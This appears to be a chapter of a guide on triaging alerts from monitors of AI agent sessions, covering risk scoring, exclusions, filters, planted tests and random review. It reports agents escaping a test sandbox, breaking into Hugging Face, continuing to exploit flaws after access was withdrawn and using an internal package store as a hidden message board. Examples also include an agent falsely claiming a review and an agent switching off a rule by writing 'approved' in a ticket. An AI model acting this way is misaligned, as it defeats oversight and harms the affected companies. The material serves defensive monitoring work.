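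The product lets reviewers distinguish a faulty alert from a correct alert about harmless activity. "Confirm safe" marks a false positive and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. "Dismiss risk" closes the alert but lets the system continue to flag such activity, and Microsoft recommends it for what it calls a benign true positive. A reviewer who cleared the harmless twin should choose "Dismiss risk", because "Confirm safe" would train the baseline to ignore found tokens, including the one in the token session.

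## How alerts are ranked, suppressed and checked for missed cases

In the fleet example, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate raises about 104 alerts a day, and one reviewer has time for 48. The company can rank the alerts so the reviewer starts with the most important, or suppress some so they never enter the queue. Either method can hide a harmful session, so the company also has to look for the cases it missed.

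### Risk-based alerting

Security teams often rank alerts by severity, a rating that a detection rule's author assigns to whatever the rule looks for. This rating doesn't reflect what else is happening. In risk-based alerting, a method that became popular among users of Splunk's security software, teams consider alerts together. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in one day could mean that malicious software is stealing data.

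Teams that adopted the method have reported large gains, including one that cut its alerts by 80%. But a drop in alerts doesn't show how many true ones were lost along with the false ones. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) reported the first systematic test in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* They treated the method as a way to rank alerts by score, with analysts starting at the top and stopping when they run out of time.

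The table gives the average AUROC for each of five signals tested on eight sets of alerts. AUROC here is the chance that a true alert ranks above a false one, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Signal | What raises an alert's score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The rule's author rated the threat as serious | 0.72 |
| Accumulation | Many alerts on the same machine within a minute | 0.81 |
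| Variety | Many different rules firing on the same machine within an hour | 0.87 |
| Rarity | Few other alerts of this kind within a day | 0.48 |
| Irregular timing | Alerts of this kind don't recur at regular intervals | 0.57 |
| All five combined | A high weighted average | 0.92 |

Ranking by the variety of alerts works better than adding them up because a misconfigured program can set off one rule hundreds of times, while an attack with several steps tends to set off several rules. Checking for irregular timing is meant to separate attacks from scheduled jobs, such as a nightly backup.

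Ranking alerts by rarity did no better than chance overall, and the results varied widely. In one simulated network, it ranked alerts about network traffic almost perfectly (0.99) but put alerts from the computers' own logs nearly in reverse order (0.07). The attack had caused a third of the log alerts, so alerts about the attack weren't rare. This is another reason not to treat behaviour as harmful just because it is unusual.

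To combine the signals, Uetz and colleagues gave each alert five scores between 0 and 1 and took a weighted average. The weights that worked best came, on average, to

score = 0.12 × severity + 0.24 × accumulation + 0.44 × variety + 0.10 × rarity + 0.10 × irregular timing

The weights for each dataset were the average of the best weights for the other seven, because choosing weights on the same data used to test them would have inflated the result. The 0.92 comes from this stricter test.

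Two datasets show what the ranking could do for a team that has time to read only a tenth of its alerts.

| | AIT-ADS (network alerts) | DEDALE |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 9,186 | 1,819 |
| True alerts | 44 | 51 |
| True alerts in the top tenth, ranked by severity | 28.6 | 7.7 |
| True alerts in the top tenth, ranked by all five signals | 43 | 50 |

The severity figures are averages because many alerts share a rating, which makes their order arbitrary. In both cases the combined ranking missed only one true alert. Ranking can reduce the work of finding true alerts, but false ones can still be common. The top tenth of the AIT-ADS alerts contained about 876 false ones, so more than 95% of what the analysts read would have been false.

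The tests have other limits. Only one dataset recorded ordinary activity at a real company, and even there the researchers simulated the attack. Four of the eight datasets covered less than two hours. The best version uses alerts from before and after the one it is scoring, so with a one-hour window it has to wait 30 minutes. When it could use only earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell to 0.75, barely better than severity alone.

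### Scoring agent sessions

Uetz and colleagues grouped alerts by computer or network address. A company that monitors agents could group its alerts by session, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Some of the method would carry over easily. A session has a clear start and end, so it could replace the time window. A review after the session wouldn't have to wait for later alerts, because the log would already be complete. The company could also score the session as a whole, since a session risk report covers the whole session rather than a single alert.

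The table applies the average weights to three invented sessions. The token session sets off three rules, for opening a file that contains a credential, pushing with that credential, and claiming a review that isn't in the log. The harmless twin sets off only the first two. In the last session, an agent repairing a login page sets off one low-severity rule 30 times by opening files that mention passwords.

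| | Token session | Harmless twin | Login repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Accumulation | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Variety | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rarity | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Irregular timing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Combined score** | **0.65** | **0.50** | **0.44** |

The login repair ranks last despite having by far the most alerts. This is right because all 30 come from the same mistake. The token session would get the same score as its twin, but it ranks higher because one rule checks the closing message.

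The main weakness may be that agents can do serious harm while setting off few alerts. Accumulation and variety worked well in the tests because the attacks had many steps, such as breaking in, gaining privileges and copying files. An agent that emails a customer list to the wrong person may do all the damage in one call and set off only one rule. A method that gives more than two-thirds of the weight to accumulation and variety would put this serious leak near the bottom of the queue. A company could guard against this by sending alerts of the highest severity to a reviewer regardless of their combined score.

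A session with 200 calls has more chances to set off different rules than one with 20, so long sessions would rank highest unless the company compared them with others of similar length. Harm can also be spread over several sessions, each with a single alert. Grouping alerts by user, credential and shared system, as well as by session, would help catch it.

Uetz and colleagues suggest showing analysts the five separate scores so they can see why an alert ranks highly. This would also help people reviewing agent sessions, although they would still need the evidence.

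### Learning what false alarms look like

Risk-based alerting uses fixed formulas. A system can instead learn from examples, but labelled alerts are scarce because somebody has to investigate each one. Sessions that a monitor has passed as safe are much easier to collect, and a few dozen are quick to verify. Yan and colleagues used 40 such sessions for each combination of monitor and test collection to find likely false alarms among the alerts.

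These known-safe sessions are a biased sample because the monitor accepted all of them, while false alarms are safe sessions that it rejected. In the fleet, they would mostly be routine test fixes in which the agent pushed to a working branch, and the harmless twin looks quite different. A program trained on routine fixes as examples of safe sessions would probably reject the twin for the same reasons the monitor did.

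The method has two stages. In the first, software adjusts the known-safe examples to resemble sessions the monitor would only just flag. It then trains a model to rank safe examples above alerts, with less pressure to lower the rank of alerts that look like possible false alarms. Rankings vary with the random settings at the start of training, so the software trains several models, then trains a final model to reproduce the order they tend to agree on.

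In the second stage, the software leaves that model unchanged and corrects its ranking. It moves an alert up if the alert resembles groups of known-safe sessions, and it also bases corrections on comparisons between alerts. The corrections are larger where the software predicts that the earlier models will agree on an alert's position.

Yan and colleagues tested the ranking on 510 alerts, 239 of which were false. They counted the false alarms among the 27 top-ranked alerts, which corresponds to a review budget of about 5% of the alerts.

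| Ranking | False alarms among the top 27 |
|---|---|
| Random order (calculated) | 12.7 |
| The monitor's own scores | 12.0 |
| A small language model asked to judge each alert again | 18.0 |
| PULDA, the strongest comparable method | 17.0 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 22.7 |

The new method found a third more false alarms than PULDA. Ranking by the monitor's own scores did no better than random order. Some figures are fractions because they are averages over three training runs.

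A larger test used 4,054 alerts from another collection. In the 5% that each method ranked as most likely to be false, or about 203 alerts, this method found 94 false alarms and PULDA found 66. More than half of this method's top-ranked alerts were therefore true, compared with about four of the top 27 in the smaller test. A company that automatically closed the alerts this method ranked highest would be closing real cases. Yan and colleagues intend the method only for setting the order of human review.

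It also needs the monitor's internal representation of each session, which a company may not be able to get from a monitor it rents.

### Which alerts to review first

The two rankings serve opposite purposes. Risk-based alerting puts the most suspicious alerts first, and Yan and colleagues put the likeliest false alarms first.

Starting with the most suspicious alerts is better for catching harm. If both rankings were perfect, a reviewer of the fleet's alerts who started with the most suspicious would find the day's four or five harmful sessions immediately, while one who started with the likeliest false alarms would read 48 alerts and find no harm. Starting with likely false alarms also has little use in the fleet because 96% of alerts are false, so a reviewer could find plenty by picking at random. It is more useful when the mix of true and false alerts is closer to even, as it was in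 the smaller test.

Engineers can read false alarms to find out what causes them. Suppose 60 of the fleet's 100 daily false alarms come from a rule that flags dummy passwords in test files as real ones. After reading five of them, an engineer could correct the rule and save ten hours of review every day. A company might therefore keep 40 of its 48 daily reviews for suspicious alerts and use the other eight for likely false alarms, at least until it has fixed the most common causes.

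Ranking alerts should take into account how serious the problem would be as well as how likely it is. One alert might have a 50% chance of being a mistake that takes an hour to fix, and another a 5% chance of being a leak that takes 100 hours. The expected repair time is half an hour for the mistake and five hours for the leak, so the possible leak should come first. The calculation is rough, because the probabilities are guesses and some damage can't be measured in hours.

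### Exclusions and how long they last

Ranking leaves every alert in the queue, although the reviewer may never reach the lowest-ranked ones. Exclusions, the usual remedy for benign triggers, keep alerts out of the queue. Each exclusion can be reasonable when someone adds it, but people rarely remove them.

In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) examined nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of security detection rules that many organisations use. They wrote software to compare successive versions of each rule and find changes to its exclusions, the conditions that make it ignore some events. The software counted 1,642 additions and 304 withdrawals, or more than five additions for each withdrawal. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions had changed, 481 ended up ignoring more than they did at the start, and 37 ignored less.

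An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Maintainers made about three-quarters of removals within a year. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular method of attack, although an exclusion there leaves a gap that no other rule fills.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions can go unreviewed because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops the alert that would have led somebody to reconsider it.

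One example is a rule about a Windows component that backup programs use and that ransomware uses before encrypting files. Of the 27 exclusions the rule has had, 24 remain, and a maintainer rewrote the other three in a slightly different form. In October 2022 the rule began to ignore everything in the main folders for installed programs. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace that exclusion with the names of their own backup programs, but the public version still had it three and a half years later.

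The counts are approximate. In a manual check of 120 changes, about 83% of the additions that the software identified and the checker could classify were real. Sigma is a public collection, so the study doesn't show what companies do with their own copies. An old exclusion may still be appropriate, because whether the activity is harmless depends on the organisation, which the researchers couldn't observe.

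An attacker could exploit about 64% of the exclusions based on file locations just by giving a program the right file name, with no special access. An agent could also exploit an exclusion, even without meaning to. For example, if a rule ignores direct pushes whenever the ticket contains the word "approved", an agent that can comment on tickets can switch off the rule by writing that word in a comment.

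### What an exclusion should record

After reviewing the harmless twin, a company might tell the monitor to ignore pushes to main by the payments team's agents. That would get rid of the false alarm, but it would also hide the token session, which came from the same team. A narrower exclusion could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The ticket names both the deployment token and the main branch, and a colleague's own account approved the change before the push |
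| Reason | Some releases need a direct push; reviewers closed three such alerts in May |
| Owner | A named engineer on the payments team |
| Expiry | 90 days after approval |
| Retest | The token session must still raise an alert, and the harmless twin must not |

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend giving each exclusion an expiry or review date, so that somebody has to decide to keep it. They also recommend checking how broad an exclusion is, and whether another rule covers the same threat, before anyone approves it. They didn't test either recommendation.

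An owner is useful because people add exclusions when there are too many alerts, and usually nobody is responsible for removing them later. Recording the reason for an exclusion lets a later reader tell whether it still applies. The retest should also run whenever the company changes the agent, the rule or the ticket system, since any of these changes could make the exclusion cover more than its owner intended.

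The monitor should keep recording sessions even when an exclusion suppresses their alerts. If the number of these sessions jumps from two a week to 50, the owner should find out why. Reading a few of them at random would also replace some of the evidence the alerts used to provide.

### What filters lose

Many systems put a second check between the monitor and the reviewer. The sceptical verifier in Transluce's study, for example, could overturn severe verdicts. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes another such check, for network security. One language model chooses which logs to search, a second summarises the results, and a third uses the summary to label the alert malicious, benign or uncertain, or to request one more search.

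Eilertsen and colleagues report that the models gave much more accurate verdicts with this procedure than without it. But they used data from only two half-hour periods on one server, one with an attack and one without, which is too little variety to show how many true alerts such a filter would close in practice. The last model also sees only the summary, so it could close a true alert if the summary leaves something out.

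Losses multiply over several stages. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions, a filter keeps 90% of those, and reviewers correctly escalate 80% of what they receive. The share that gets through is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648

or about 65%. The fleet has five harmful sessions a day, so on average people would act on 3.2 of them.

This multiplication is exact if the company measures each stage on the harmful sessions that the previous stage passed on. If it tests each stage separately on the same full set, multiplying works only when the stages' errors are independent. The overall share would be as high as 80% if all three stages failed on the same difficult sessions, and 60% if each failed on different ones.

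A filter that loses true cases can still help. Suppose this one also removes 90% of false alarms.

| Daily average in the fleet | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in the queue | 104 | 14 |
| Harmful sessions in the queue | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| Alerts that one reviewer can read | 48 | all 14 |
| Harmful sessions among those | 2.1 | 4.05 |
| Harmful sessions escalated | 1.7 | 3.2 |

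Without the filter, the reviewer reads less than half of the queue in no particular order and so misses more than half of the harmful sessions in it. The filter discards about one harmful session every two days but nearly doubles the number that somebody acts on. If the company had enough reviewers to read all 104 alerts equally well, they would escalate 3.6 harmful sessions a day. The filter would then slightly reduce detection, though it would still save 15 hours of work a day.

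### Planted test sessions

A company can measure its losses by planting sessions that it knows to be harmful and following them through the system. It might copy the log of a routine test fix and insert a push with a found token, then submit the copy for monitoring along with the day's real sessions. With 100 planted sessions, the results might be as follows:

| Stage | Planted sessions remaining |
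|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 |
| Kept by the filter | 81 |
| Escalated by reviewers | 65 |

The table shows that improving review would help most, because reviewers dismissed 16 of the 100 planted sessions, while the filter removed nine and the monitor missed ten. These numbers are uncertain, since catching 65 out of 100 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 55% to 74%.

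Reviewers shouldn't know which sessions are planted, or they may read those more carefully. But someone else must know, so that a reviewer's verdict on a planted session doesn't hold up a real release or cancel a real token. Reading 81 planted sessions at ten minutes each takes more than 13 hours, so the company might spread them over a month.

The main weakness of planted sessions is that they contain only the kinds of harm somebody thought to plant. They may also be too easy. If every planted token session has an obvious push and a false claim of review, a good score is weak evidence that the system would catch an agent that quietly reads files it has no reason to read.

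### Random review of unflagged sessions

In random review, reviewers read a random sample of the sessions that raised no alert. This can turn up harm that nobody anticipated, because it doesn't depend on a rule, a monitor or a list of known threats. If reviewers find no harm, how much they can conclude depends on the size of the sample.

If a share *p* of unflagged sessions is harmful, the chance that *n* of them chosen at random contain no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a sample contains no harm, the highest value of *p* still reasonably compatible with it is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3 ÷ *n*.

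| Clean sessions reviewed | Upper limit on the harmful share (95% confidence) | Review time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 10,000 hours |

A sample of 300 unflagged sessions with no harmful ones can't rule out that the monitor misses the great majority of harmful sessions. The rate of harm among unflagged sessions could still be 1%, which would be 99 harmful sessions a day across the fleet, while the monitor catches only 4.5. In the example, the actual rate is about one in 20,000, and confirming that would take one person about five years.

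These limits also assume that reviewers recognise harm whenever they see it. If they recognise only 80% of it, the limit for a sample of 300 in which they find no harm is about 1.25%.

Random review finds harmful sessions far more often among alerts that a filter has discarded than among unflagged sessions. In the fleet, the filter discards about 90 false alarms and 0.45 harmful sessions a day, so about one discarded alert in 200 is harmful. Somebody who read five discarded alerts a day would find a harmful session about every 40 days, compared with about every 11 years if they read five unflagged sessions a day. Reviewing sessions that an exclusion removed, or that scored just below the monitor's threshold, would also find harm more often if it is more common in those groups.

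The company should still read some ordinary unflagged sessions. They are the only place to find harm that the monitor doesn't recognise at all, and a small sample would probably reveal a common problem, such as agents overselling their work in a third of sessions.

### What outsiders can learn from published figures

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines what AI companies publish about monitoring the agents their own staff use. In offline monitoring, monitors and people review an agent's actions after it has carried them out. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about it, and outsiders can't judge from their figures how well it works overall.

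GovAI found that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions, but not how many of those transcripts reach a person after later filters. In the example of planted sessions above, that would be like publishing the 90 but not the 81 or the 65.

GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report what share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment.
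2. Report what share of synthetic attacks the system sends to human review.
3. Report what share of those the reviewers escalate.
4. Report how much time passes between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they might face.

An outsider could use the first three figures to estimate how much harm the whole system misses. The share of sessions monitored matters as much as the other two. For example, if a system reads half of all sessions and catches 65% of the attacks in them, it catches only about 33% of attacks overall, assuming attacks are spread evenly across sessions.

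The list has no figure for false alarms, though. A company could send every synthetic attack to human review by sending everything there, but its reviewers would then have far too much to read. Publishing the number of alerts per reviewer and the share that turn out to be true would show whether the results depend on more review than the company can sustain.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

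People can also receive a true warning and not stop the activity. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team had noticed in late May that agents were using a software flaw to reach the internet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI let the evaluation run.

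Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI withdrew the agents' access, but agents kept finding flaws to exploit through May and June. They had also turned Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, into a message board. In early July, heavy use by agents caused an Artifactory outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the system. The leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

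People at OpenAI had noticed both the agents' activity in May and the outage in July, but those handling the outage lacked the information that would have explained it. If the company had grouped warnings by shared system, as risk-based alerting groups alerts on one computer, they might have had a record of the earlier activity, though they would still have had to recognise what it meant.

The tests also ran without the software that normally reviews and blocks risky activity. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info* quotes OpenAI's claim that its current monitor, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this judgement about one incident whose outcome it already knew. The claim does not establish how often the same monitor would have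 alerted the team to permitted hacking, which agents are supposed to do in such a test, or whether the team would have stopped the evaluation.

There is little independent evidence on how staff handled the early warnings in May. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days of work at OpenAI by two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the non-profit Redwood Research. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The main source on the May warnings is OpenAI itself, which concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.
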